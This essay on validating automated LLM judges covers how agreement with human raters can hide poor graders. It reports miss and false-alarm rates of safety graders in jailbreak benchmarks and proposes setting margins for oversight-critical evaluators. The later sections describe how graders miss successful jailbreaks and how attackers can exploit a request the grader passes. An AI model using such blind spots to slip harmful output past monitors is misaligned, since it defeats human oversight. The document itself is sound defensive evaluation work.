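The margins set by simulation have a better basis than those set by convention, because their rate of wrong passes is known. But the simulations count every error equally, so they can't show how many missed harms would be too many. None of the four margins depends on the consequences of a wrong verdict.

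## Human raters as an imperfect standard

Comparing an automated judge with human raters can show only that the judge is about as good as those raters. How useful this is depends on how often the raters are right and whether each case has a single right answer.

### Human agreement as a ceiling

Researchers usually treat the agreement rate between two human raters as the highest rate an automated judge can reach. If two careful raters match on 80% of responses, the other 20% are mistakes, borderline cases and differences of opinion, and no judge can match both raters on those. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect users' opinions of language models, calls human agreement "the practical ceiling for an automated scorer" on subjective criteria.

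A judge can agree with human raters more closely than they agree with each other, because both raters in a pair make errors and a perfect judge makes none. On yes-or-no questions with independent errors, two raters who are each 90% accurate match 82% of the time, but a perfect judge would match either of them 90% of the time. Agreeing with the average of several raters is also easier than agreeing with one, because averaging reduces noise. *Rating the Pitch* compares the judge's correlation with the average of three raters to the correlation between pairs of single raters, which favors the judge.

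When human raters barely agree with one another, even a good judge can't be expected to correlate strongly with their average rating. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated models' reasoning about human rights cases. Agreement on comprehensiveness was much lower among the annotators (alpha = 0.09) than among three automated judges (alpha = 0.41). Each judge's correlation with the annotators' average was only 0.16 to 0.33, and the paper concludes that the judges follow a shared pattern of their own. That is plausible, but the annotators' average is mostly noise. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48.

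A judge can agree with human raters about as well as they agree with each other and still fail on clear cases. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), people and a judge used four categories to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user challenged it. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was 0.54. The paper suggests that the distinction is hard for everyone, but the judge also missed distinctions that both experts could draw. When the two experts gave the same answer, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time with the four categories, and 85.2% of the time when the only categories were "kept" and "dropped".

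### What a majority label hides

Many teams combine several people's labels into one by majority vote. A 6–4 split and a unanimous verdict then produce the same label, and a judge that agrees with the four is penalized as much as one that contradicts all ten. On a response with a 6–4 split, a rater picked at random from the ten would match the majority only 60% of the time. As Omar and colleagues point out, a judge's score against majority labels is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would score.

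Average agreement across individual raters is ambiguous too. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people checked each label in a sample of machine-made safety labels. Individual raters matched the labels on models' responses 72.6% of the time. That average could arise if about seven in ten people accepted each label, in which case a majority vote would confirm every label, or if people were unanimous on every response, in which case the vote would reject more than a quarter of the labels.

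Raters sometimes disagree because more than one answer is defensible. A sarcastic remark may be an insult on one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater may consider several ratings correct. Many rating tasks still force the rater to choose one.

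Forcing raters to choose one label can favour the wrong judge, because people and language models may settle ambiguous cases differently. Imagine 100 responses, of which 60 have one reasonable label and 40 could reasonably be called either safe or unsafe. Raters forced to choose call all 40 safe. Judge A labels the 60 clear responses correctly and calls the other 40 unsafe. Judge B gets 10 of the clear responses wrong and calls the other 40 safe. Judge B therefore agrees with the raters on 90 responses and Judge A on only 60, although every label Judge A gave was reasonable.

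| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches people's forced choice | 60% | 90% |
| Gives a label that people consider reasonable | 100% | 90% |

A team that validates on forced choices picks judge B, the only one that ever gives an indefensible verdict.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every rating they consider reasonable, called a "response set", and comparing judges with people on those sets. They tested this on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models. Judges selected by the usual forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets.

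The remedy requires new ratings, since a single forced label doesn't show which other labels the rater would have accepted. A safety grader still has to block or pass each response. Under forced choice, that decision depends on the raters' habits, but with response sets a team can set an explicit rule, such as blocking anything that a third of raters think could reasonably be called unsafe.

### How poor raters hide a poor judge

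Where a right answer does exist, raters' mistakes make a bad judge look closer to human performance than it is. Let $h$ be the accuracy of each person and $j$ the accuracy of the judge. Half of the responses are unsafe, everyone is as accurate on unsafe responses as on safe ones, and all errors are independent. Two verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rates of agreement between two people and between the judge and a person are

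$$A_{HH} = h^2 + (1-h)^2 \qquad\qquad A_{JH} = jh + (1-j)(1-h)$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$A_{JH} - A_{HH} = (j-h)\,h - (j-h)(1-h) = (j-h)(2h-1)$$

The judge's extra errors reduce agreement when the person is right, but increase it when the person is wrong. These two effects partly cancel, leaving the factor $2h-1$. In each row of the table, the judge is 10 points less accurate than the people.

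| People's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Two people agree | Judge and a person agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 74% | 8 points |
| 70% | 60% | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| 60% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

With a margin of 5 points, the first judge should fail, while the other two will pass if the sample is large enough. The second judge is only one point inside the margin, so a non-inferiority test with 80% power would need about 22,000 responses, each labelled by two people. The third judge, which decides by coin toss, would need only about 2,600. A study with raters this poor lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

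In principle a team can undo the shrinkage. The factor $2h-1$ is Youden's J again, this time for the human raters. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives corrections for medical tests that divide by the J of the imperfect standard. In the simple case here, human agreement of 58% implies that $h$ is 70%, and the judge's accuracy is then

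$$j = \frac{A_{JH} + h - 1}{2h - 1} = \frac{0.54 + 0.70 - 1}{0.40} = 0.60$$

The division also magnifies noise. With $h$ at 70%, an error of 2 points in the measured agreement becomes an error of 5 points in the estimate of the judge's accuracy. A worse problem is that the calculation assumes the errors are independent.

### Errors that people and the judge share

Some cases are hard for both people and models, so their errors are seldom independent. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two people and two language models scored answers to riddles from many cultures. When the models disagreed about whether an answer was right, the people disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the models agreed.

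The correction overestimates accuracy when raters find the same cases hard. If all raters get the same half of the cases right and guess on the rest, they are 75% accurate and agree with one another 75% of the time. The formula would estimate their accuracy at 85% from that agreement.

If human raters and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the result can be much more misleading. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes an invented example that applies directly to safety grading. Of 1,000 responses, 200 are unsafe. Human raters catch 100 of these and raise no false alarms, while the judge catches 160. If their errors were independent, the judge would flag 80 of the 100 that the raters caught, and its measured miss rate would be 20%, which is correct. But if the judge tends to catch the same cases as the raters (a correlation of 0.4), it flags 96 of those 100.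 Its measured miss rate is then 4%, although it still misses 40 of the 200 unsafe responses. The 64 unsafe responses that only the judge caught count as false alarms.

No test of agreement can detect an error that the judge and all the raters share. If they all call a response safe, the labels are the same whether or not it is safe. Adding raters doesn't help if they make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues simulated a bias common to the human raters and the judge. AltRA-Test still rejected nearly all judges that were noisier than the humans, but it could not reveal the shared bias.

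Human raters and an automated judge may make the same error of favoring certain styles of answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tried to predict labels in five public datasets from the surface form of the texts alone. They reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. This doesn't prove that people voted for style, because good answers may also differ from bad ones in form. But a judge could reach that level of agreement without assessing the content.

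Using other language models as raters makes shared errors more likely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, even those from different companies. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checks its judges against four people and two frontier models, and sensibly reports agreement with each group separately and with both combined.

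### Expert raters

More accurate raters weaken the masking effect. If a judge is 10 points less accurate than the raters, the measured gap is twice as large when the raters are 90% accurate as when they are 70% accurate. But experts cost more, and they don't always agree. The kappa between the two experts was 0.54.

Experts can also miss the same things as an automated judge if they have only the same evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that finds infections around the roots of teeth, discusses studies in which experts label the same X-ray that the software reads. These labels are enough to show that the software finds what an expert would see in the image, but not that it detects the disease, since the X-ray may not show it. Likewise, a person who reads the same transcript as a safety grader can confirm that the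 text looks harmless, but not that the instructions in it wouldn't work. Checking that takes more than reading, such as running any code in the transcript, which can be slow or dangerous.

In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA suggests that an expert panel may be able to construct a reference standard where none exists. It recommends that the panel work independently of the new test's results and ideally finish before anyone collects specimens.

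### Rechecking disagreements

A cheaper option is adjudication, in which another person settles the cases where the judge and the raters disagree. The adjudicator should not know which verdict came from the judge. Even then, rechecking only the disagreements gives a biased result.

In an FDA example, 220 patients take both a new test and an imperfect older one. The two tests disagree on 9 patients, and a perfect third test agrees with the new test on 8 of them. If researchers use the third test to correct the older results for only those 9 patients, the new test appears to miss 1 of 46 sick patients, or 2.2%. It actually misses 7 of 51, or 13.7%. Both tests missed 6 other sick patients, and nobody rechecked them because the tests agreed.

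In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers reviewed 46 cases where models and annotators disagreed and found that the annotators were wrong in a significant portion of them. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know how often both were wrong on the same case.

The remedy is to recheck some agreements as well. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how false claims mislead language models, a third annotator received ten replies on which the first annotator and an automated grader had differed, plus ten on which two people had agreed, included as a hidden check. Ten agreements are enough to expose a careless third annotator but too few to measure how often both raters are wrong when such errors are rare. In the FDA's example, both tests are wrong about 7 of the 211 patients on whom they agree, and a random recheck of 50 of those patients would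 miss all 7 about 15% of the time.

### Cases with a known answer

Researchers can avoid relying on raters' verdicts by building cases whose answer they already know. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rule the judge applies, while keeping its topic and structure, and checks whether the verdict changes. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) damages good texts to several known degrees and checks whether an automated measure's scores track the damage.

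For *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, researchers planted one mistake in each of 120 correct solutions. Half were wrong digits and half were conceptual mistakes, such as a misstated formula. None of the four judges tested labelled more than about a third of the conceptual mistakes as errors.

Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style, while others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim. The first figure is not enough on its own, because a judge that always gives the same verdict would score 100% on it.

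Somebody still has to confirm that an edit changes what the right answer is. Chen and colleagues used human annotators, because a language model checking the edits could share the judges' errors, and required agreement of at least 0.75. The annotators' task was easier than ordinary rating because they knew what to look for. Planted mistakes may also be unlike natural ones, so a judge's miss rate on them may differ from its miss rate in use.

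The answer recorded as correct can also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that converted reviewers' comments on contracts into test labels, and recorded "no violation" whenever a certain string was missing. An AI agent correctly reported that a contract lacked required tax clauses, and the judge marked the report as a false alarm. Another test case required the agent to treat a full stop as a fatal violation. This case was useful because no system could pass it honestly, so a perfect score showed that something was wrong.

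### When the judge is better than the raters

A judge that matches people's labels 70% of the time could be perfect while the people are 70% accurate, or it could be 70% accurate while the people are perfect. Both cases give the same agreement because the formula for $A_{JH}$ is unchanged when $h$ and $j$ are swapped. The FDA warns that a new test that agrees poorly with an imperfect standard may be better or worse than that standard, and that statistics cannot determine which.

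How often human raters agree with one another is a clue to their accuracy. Perfect raters always agree, while independent raters who are 70% accurate agree only 58% of the time. If the judge agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, it may well be more accurate than they are, or it may only be better at reproducing their shared mistakes. Suppose all the raters overlook one kind of harm and otherwise make occasional random mistakes. A judge that overlooks the same harm but makes no other mistakes will agree with each rater more often than the raters agree with one another, and more often than a perfect judge would.

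To show that a judge is better than people, a team can give both the same cases with known answers and run a non-inferiority or superiority test on their accuracy. The result supports a claim about cases of that kind, but it is weaker evidence about cases too difficult for anyone to construct or check, where a better judge would be most useful.

"Validated against humans" can therefore mean that the judge is about as good as another rater from the same pool, or that it is accurate by a standard that people established independently. Most validations support the first meaning at best. The FDA recommends reserving "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard, and using "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" otherwise. Under that convention, if a grader passes 6 of the 20 responses that ordinary raters called unsafe, its positive percent agreement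 is 70% and its miss rate is unknown.

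## What safety graders get wrong

Several recent studies give enough detail to calculate how often a safety grader flags responses that humans labeled safe and how often it misses ones they labeled harmful. Most of these studies concern responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

### Misses in a jailbreak benchmark

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily jailbreaks could get leading models to help with weapons or hacking. Its grader uses GPT-5.4-mini to score each response on how fully it complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is to that request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A response counts as a successful jailbreak only if all three scores reach their thresholds.

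To check the grader, FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the leaderboard, had five members of its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, label 600 responses. The labellers were not weapons experts, but they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80 on the fifth of the sample that two people labelled. The grader agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of responses. It wrongly flagged only 8 of 354 safe responses (2.3%) but missed 58 of 246 successful jailbreaks (23.6%).

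| Domain | Jailbreaks missed | Miss rate (95% interval) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 | 33% (23–46%) | 0 of 20 |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 | 27% (17–40%) | 1 of 85 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 | 23% (13–37%) | 2 of 91 |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 | 19% (10–33%) | 5 of 66 |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 | 11% (5–24%) | 0 of 92 |

The grader's miss rate was three times as high in biology as in cyber. The samples are small, and a test of whether all five miss rates are equal gives p = 0.11, so chance could explain much of the spread. The rates may still differ, though, and anyone relying on this grader in biology should plan for a miss rate well above the average.

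These figures come from a second round of labelling. In the first round, the miss rate was 28.5% and the false-alarm rate was 2.9%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 responses where the grader and the human label disagreed, without seeing either one, and changed 18 of the human labels. Nobody relabelled the 516 responses where they agreed, so the second round could only improve the grader's figures. If 16 of the 330 responses that both had called safe were actually jailbreaks, the miss rate would be back at 28%.

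The makeup of the sample matters even more. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* drew 400 of its responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, choosing roughly equal numbers that its grader had flagged and passed. About 97% of these flagged responses and 28% of the passed ones were jailbreaks. If the grader flagged only 200 of 1,000 responses and the same proportions held, it would miss 54% of the jailbreaks.

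Even a miss rate of 23.6% affects the leaderboard's main measure. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. With the grader's overall error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. With the miss rate for biology, a jailbreak that worked every time would score only 67% on average. The grader's errors may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four newest models. They can't fully explain it, because ten jailbreaks chosen by an expert did reach 75% in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

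Timm and colleagues acknowledge the misses but argue that they don't affect comparisons between models, because the error rates are similar across models. The miss rates for Gemini and Grok are close, at 24.7% and 23.0%. But the argument lacks evidence for the most robust models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which have no miss rate because the final labels include no successful jailbreak of either. (The first labellers found five for GPT-5.5, all of which the grader had missed, but the reviewers reclassified all five as safe.) The conclusion is probably still right, since people read 100 randomly chosen responses from each of these two models and ended up labelling none of them a jailbreak.

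### A grader that never finds harm

A much worse grader can still have a respectable agreement rate. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models label the same responses to jailbreaks as refusal, evasion, compliance with the harmful request, or gibberish. The table covers 900 responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B. The reference is another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which labeled 128 of them compliant.

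| Grader | Share it called compliant | Of the reference's 128, also called compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.9% | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 14.2% | 128 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.9% | 121 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.2% | 119 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.9% | 117 |

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a single graphics processor, agreed with the reference on 78.0% of the 900 responses. It labeled none of them compliant. Of the 128 that the reference classed as compliant, it called 96 evasions and 32 refusals. Its agreement rate looks good only because the reference classed most responses as refusals. A grader that answered "refusal" every time would have agreed on 71.6%.

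On these responses, the highest compliance rate is 22 times the lowest nonzero rate. On 900 responses from another model, the rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, a 25-fold difference. Without the three smallest graders, the ratio falls to between two and three on both sets. The same attack could therefore look harmless or quite effective depending on the grader.

None of the eight graders is known to be right, but the reference probably finds too little harm. Volunteers who labelled a sample of 89 Gemma responses found compliance in an estimated 28%, against 15% for the reference on the same sample. The 28% is a rough figure because the sample was small, but if it is even roughly correct, the small graders are further from people than from Gemini.

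When harm is rare, a grader that misses most of it could still pass an equivalence test on flag rates. In a further set of 900 responses, the reference labeled only 41 as compliant, and Llama 3.1 8B labeled 2 of those 41 as compliant. It missed 95% of the responses the reference flagged, yet it would pass the test with a margin of 6 percentage points.

Bin Safi recommends publishing how often the grader used each label, which requires no extra grading. A grader that reports 180 evasions and no compliance in 900 responses to jailbreaks needs a closer look, whatever its agreement rate. A grader's size alone doesn't predict this problem. The smaller gpt-oss model finds about as much compliance as the larger one, and earlier work found that a small model trained specifically for safety grading can match a large general one. Several studies that Bin Safi cites found that the wording of a response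 can also mislead a grader.

### Dividing by the wrong total

A published "false negative rate" may not be the share of actual violations that the judge missed. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) sent harmful requests in English and Hausa to three models and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Two experts checked 270 of its verdicts and agreed with 86.7% of them. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, and comments that the judge misses one violation in ten and "is rarely too strict". But the two rates add up to the 13.3% of verdicts that the experts disagreed with, so they appear to be shares of all the verdicts checked.

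Both rates use all 270 responses as the denominator. There were 26 misses (26/270 = 9.6%) and 10 false alarms (10/270 = 3.7%). A miss rate should divide the misses by the number of unsafe responses, which the paper doesn't state, but its precision figure of 94.4% is enough to estimate it:

1. If 94.4% of the judge's flags were right, 5.6% were wrong. Those were the 10 false alarms, so the judge raised about 10 / 0.056 = 179 flags, of which 169 were right.
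2. The number of unsafe responses was therefore about 169 + 26 = 195.
3. The miss rate was about 26 / 195 = 13%.
4. The other 75 responses were safe, so the false-alarm rate was about 10 / 75 = 13%.

The judge was thus about as likely to flag a safe response as to pass an unsafe one. The error in the miss rate is modest here because nearly three quarters of the responses were unsafe, but it grows as unsafe responses become rarer. For the example grader, which missed 6 of 20 unsafe responses in a sample of 100, the same calculation would give a miss rate of 6% (6/100) instead of 30% (6/20).

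A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading when harm is rare. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. MagicSchool uses 21 graders, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a pupil in crisis or cutting a reply short. Flagged responses go to an analyst rather than being blocked, and the analyst decides whether the product needs to change.

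On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, the 21 original graders raised 4,002 flags, and only 24 of them (0.6%) were right. But each grader judged every case, for a total of 52,122 verdicts, so the 3,978 wrong flags amount to a false-alarm rate of only about 7.6%. Analysts wasted nearly all their time because real failures were so rare.

The team ran most graders several times on each case and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. It chose the best model for each grader and rewrote the instructions to count only clear and serious failures. The revised graders raised 88 flags, of which 43 (48.9%) were right, and the false-alarm rate fell below 0.1%. The earlier and later precision figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags but checked all the later ones by hand. It also tuned the graders on the same benchmark it used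 to test them. Neither problem seems large enough to explain an eightyfold improvement.

Changes like these could easily have made the graders miss more failures. To check for this, the team wrote 570 artificial severe failures, and a person confirmed that each was a clear violation. The revised graders caught all 570. The evidence is weaker for individual graders because each was tested on only some of these cases. One grader caught all 12 of its cases, but the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate has a lower limit of 73.5%. Even for the grader with the most cases, 79, the lower limit is 95.4%.

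The test also provides no evidence about less obvious failures, which the new rule is most likely to miss. If a single run catches a certain kind of failure 80% of the time, and the runs are independent, all five runs catch it only 33% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure misses on ordinary failures, and say that the rule would be wrong for a system that moderates live conversations. It is a sensible compromise for a queue of possible product changes, especially as the team records the cases on which the runs disagreed.

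### Relative grades from an inaccurate grader

Some benchmark designers, such as the industry consortium MLCommons, accept a high error rate in their graders and argue that comparisons between systems are still sound. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its grader missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones as unsafe. The team considers misses more dangerous than false alarms, so it tuned the grader to keep misses low even though this produced more false alarms.

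The figures come from 859 responses by 12 models. Nine people labelled the first 40 and agreed well (a reliability of 0.88), then one person labelled the rest. The team also used these responses to choose between candidate graders, so the chosen grader's error rates are probably a little higher on new responses of the same kind.

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the benchmark's unsafe-response rates as precise, but consider the grader stable enough for relative grades. Most grades depend on a system's unsafe rate divided by that of a fixed reference system. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 to just under 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". Because the same grader scores both systems, part of its error is supposed to cancel out in the ratio.

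Dividing one system's flag rate by another's removes the effect of misses but not of false alarms. A system's flag rate is the sum of correct flags, $\theta(1-m)$, and false alarms, $(1-\theta)f$, where $\theta$ is the unsafe share of its responses, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. When $f$ is zero, both flag rates contain the factor $1-m$, which cancels in the ratio. False alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. In the table, 5% of the reference system's responses and 20% of the other system's are unsafe, so the true ratio is 4. The miss rate is 16.4% throughout.

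| False-alarm rate | Reference system flagged | Other system flagged | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 4.0 | Poor |
| 10% | 13.7% | 24.7% | 1.8 | Fair |
| 37.9% | 40.2% | 47.0% | 1.2 | Good |

At the reported false-alarm rate, a system with four times the reference's unsafe rate is graded "Good". A perfectly safe system would also be "Good", with a ratio of 0.94, and a system that was unsafe every time would be "Fair", with a ratio of 2.1. The systems would still be in the correct order, but the grades would be a poor measure of how much their unsafe rates differ.

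The grader can't have made errors at these rates on the benchmark. If it flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large set. It flagged only 11.08% of responses to ordinary harmful requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. Correcting the 18.65% figure for these error rates gives a true unsafe share of −42%, which is impossible. The false-alarm rate on the jailbreak responses must have been below about 19%, perhaps because the benchmark contains more plain refusals than the validation sample did.

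A lower false-alarm rate would distort the grades less. But the mismatch also shows that the grader's error rates vary greatly between sets of responses. If they also differ between systems, even the systems' ranking can be wrong, as in Fiedler's comparison of two models on biology questions. Maple and colleagues say that the error may vary between systems, attacks and hazards, and so may not cancel out when systems are compared. Supporting the relative grades therefore requires separate error rates for each system.

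The benchmark also reports that jailbreaks raise the unsafe rate by 7.57 percentage points on average. If the grader is equally accurate on responses with and without jailbreaks, subtracting one unsafe rate from the other removes the false alarms. The measured increase is still too small, because it equals the true increase multiplied by Youden's J. Equal accuracy is unlikely, however, because responses to jailbreaks are harder to grade. Three of the eight systems appeared safer under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues list grader error as one possible explanation.

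### Which errors dominate

A grader does worst on the cases that are hardest to judge, so a sample of those cases shows how poorly it can perform. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied whether several safeguards around one model fail on the same attacks. The grader judged each response five times, and the majority verdict counted. One of the two researchers then labelled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Of these, 341 had split the five judgments, 197 had gone to a second grader because the first refused to judge them, and 80 were chosen at random from the unanimous ones.

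The automated grader flagged 342 of the 494 responses that the researcher called harmful, a recall of 0.69, and 60 of the other 124, a false-alarm rate of 48%. The grader would do better on an ordinary sample, but the unanimous verdicts weren't especially reliable either, as the researcher agreed with 63 of the 80.

A grader's refusals to judge can also distort the results. Across the study, the grader declined to score 240 of 8,003 responses, and the second grader labeled 167 of these as successful attacks. Recording refusals as "not harmful" would have lowered the main attack's measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards.

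These frequent errors did not change the study's main practical result. The best safeguard cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while replacing the grader's labels with the researcher's changed the rate for any safeguard by at most 6 percentage points. A poor grader can be good enough to detect a very large difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed are rightly more cautious about the small differences between the other safeguards.

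The table compares the studies that allow an estimate of errors against human labels.

| Sample | Agreement | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 responses, weapons and hacking | 89.0% | 58 (23.6%) | 8 (2.3%) |
| 270 responses, English and Hausa | 86.7% | 26 (about 13%) | 10 (about 13%) |
| 618 hard cases, layered safeguards | 65.7% | 152 (31%) | 60 (48%) |
| 859 responses, MLCommons | Not reported | 16.4% | 37.9% |
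| School benchmark, original graders | About 92% | Not measured | 3,978 (about 7.6%) |

Misses outnumber false alarms in the first three rows, and in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* they were 13 of 14 errors. But these counts depend on how many responses in the sample are unsafe. Four fifths of the responses in the hard cases were harmful, so the grader had many chances to miss and few to raise a false alarm. Its false alarm rate was higher than its miss rate. Only in the first row are misses clearly more common by both count and rate.

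The first two graders have nearly the same agreement rate, although one missed almost twice the share of unsafe responses that the other did. The graders in the last row have a higher agreement rate than either, even though their flags were almost always wrong.

The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on how the graders were designed. Requiring three scores to reach their thresholds, or five runs to agree, produces misses, while tuning a grader to avoid misses produces false alarms. The acceptable balance depends on the use. A strict grader suits a leaderboard whose operators want to avoid accusing a company of a failure that didn't happen. But if a developer used the leaderboard's grader to block dangerous replies, and its miss rate stayed the same, nearly a quarter of those replies would get through.

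## Setting margins for evaluators on which oversight depends

An oversight-critical evaluator is an automated judge whose verdict determines whether a dangerous output, action or model is stopped, or whether a person ever sees it. Recent papers base their margins on conventions or simulations, but the margin for an oversight-critical evaluator should be based on the consequences of its errors. The procedure below adapts the drug regulators' method. It is a proposal that no standards body has endorsed, and the calculations without a named source are part of the proposal.

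### From tolerable harm to a miss rate

Imagine a service that produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, 100 of them harmful, with a grader that blocks whatever it flags. A miss rate of 24%, about that of the jailbreak leaderboard's grader, lets 24 harmful outputs through each month. If the operator decides that 5 is the most anyone should have to bear, the limit on the miss rate is

$$m_{max} = \frac{L}{H} = \frac{5}{100} = 5\%$$

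where $L$ is the largest tolerable number of harmful outputs that get through and $H$ is the number the grader faces. No calculation can supply $L$. But "five a month" is something that users, regulators and the operator's own staff can argue about, which is hard to do with a kappa of 0.76.

Nobody knows $H$ exactly either, so the operator should use the upper end of its estimate. If there could be 200 harmful outputs a month, the limit falls to 2.5%. The limit also controls only the average number of harmful outputs missed per month. With 100 harmful outputs a month, a grader with a 5% miss rate lets more than five through in 38% of months. To let through five or fewer in 95% of months, its miss rate can be at most about 2.6%.

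For the worst harms, the same division gives limits too strict to verify by testing. If the operator could accept one miss in ten years and faced 100 attempts a month, the miss rate would have to be below 1 in 12,000. To show that, the grader would have to catch about 36,000 confirmed unsafe cases without a miss. The limit should not be loosened to make it testable, so the grader can't be the only safeguard.

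Adding a second grader helps less than it seems to, because graders tend to miss the same outputs. If two graders each miss 5% of unsafe outputs independently, 0.25% of unsafe outputs get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.21, the average that Hossain and colleagues found between judges' errors, about 1.25% get past both, five times as many. The operator therefore has to test the two graders together rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

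The limit on false alarms also depends on their consequences. If people check the flagged outputs and have time to read 5,000 safe ones a month, the false-alarm rate on a million safe outputs a month can't exceed about 0.5%. The leaderboard's grader has a rate of 2.3%, so it would send them 23,000.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges need to see, warns that when software acts on a judge's flags without human review, false alarms can leave a system worse off than doing nothing. Its results over several rounds suggest that the harm grows with the degree of automation. It recommends checking the repairs with an instrument outside the loop.

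A grader that only measures how often a model misbehaves doesn't need a limit on its own miss rate, because the operator can correct for its errors and set the limit on the model's rate of misbehavior. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes this approach, using an imperfect judge and a random sample with reference labels to test whether a model's rate of unsafe responses is above a threshold.

### Borrowing M1 and M2

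If the grader is to replace human reviewers, the drug regulators' two steps apply fairly directly. The equivalent of a placebo is no review, which lets all 100 harmful outputs through. M1 is how many of those outputs human review is known to catch, and M2 is how much of that benefit the operator can tolerate losing.

If reviewers catch 160 of 200 confirmed unsafe cases, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 85%, so M1 is 74 percentage points. Heart-drug trials often set M2 at half of M1, which here would be 37 points. A grader could then pass while catching only about 43 of the 100 harmful outputs each month. Half is clearly too large for this service, and no other fraction is right by default. An operator that could accept five extra harmful outputs a month should set M2 at 5 points. The European Medicines Agency also holds that no fraction is right by default, and says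 the margin should be considerably smaller than the effect of the least effective treatment still generally accepted as effective.

In one respect, graders are much easier to test than drugs. Giving a patient a placebo may be unethical, but nobody is harmed when reviewers and the grader judge stored outputs that won't be used. The same study can therefore measure M1 and the grader's loss on the same cases, without assuming that reviewers perform as well as they did years ago. Confirmed unsafe cases also show directly whether the study could have detected a bad grader.

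The parallel breaks down in other places:

- The human comparator may not exist. At two minutes each, reading a million outputs takes about 33,000 hours a month, or some 200 full-time reviewers. An operator that really reads a random 1% catches about one harmful output in 100, and almost any grader is non-inferior to that. For claims of relative efficacy, the European Medicines Agency wants a comparison with the most appropriate treatment, usually the best available. The equivalent here is careful review of the test cases by trained people, even if nobody could afford it for every output.
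- Reviewers can't be both the comparator and the source of the reference labels, so someone else has to confirm which cases are unsafe.
- An illness doesn't search for a drug's weak points. A person who finds one harmful request that the grader passes can send it a thousand times and tell others, so an average miss rate on past cases may not hold under attack.

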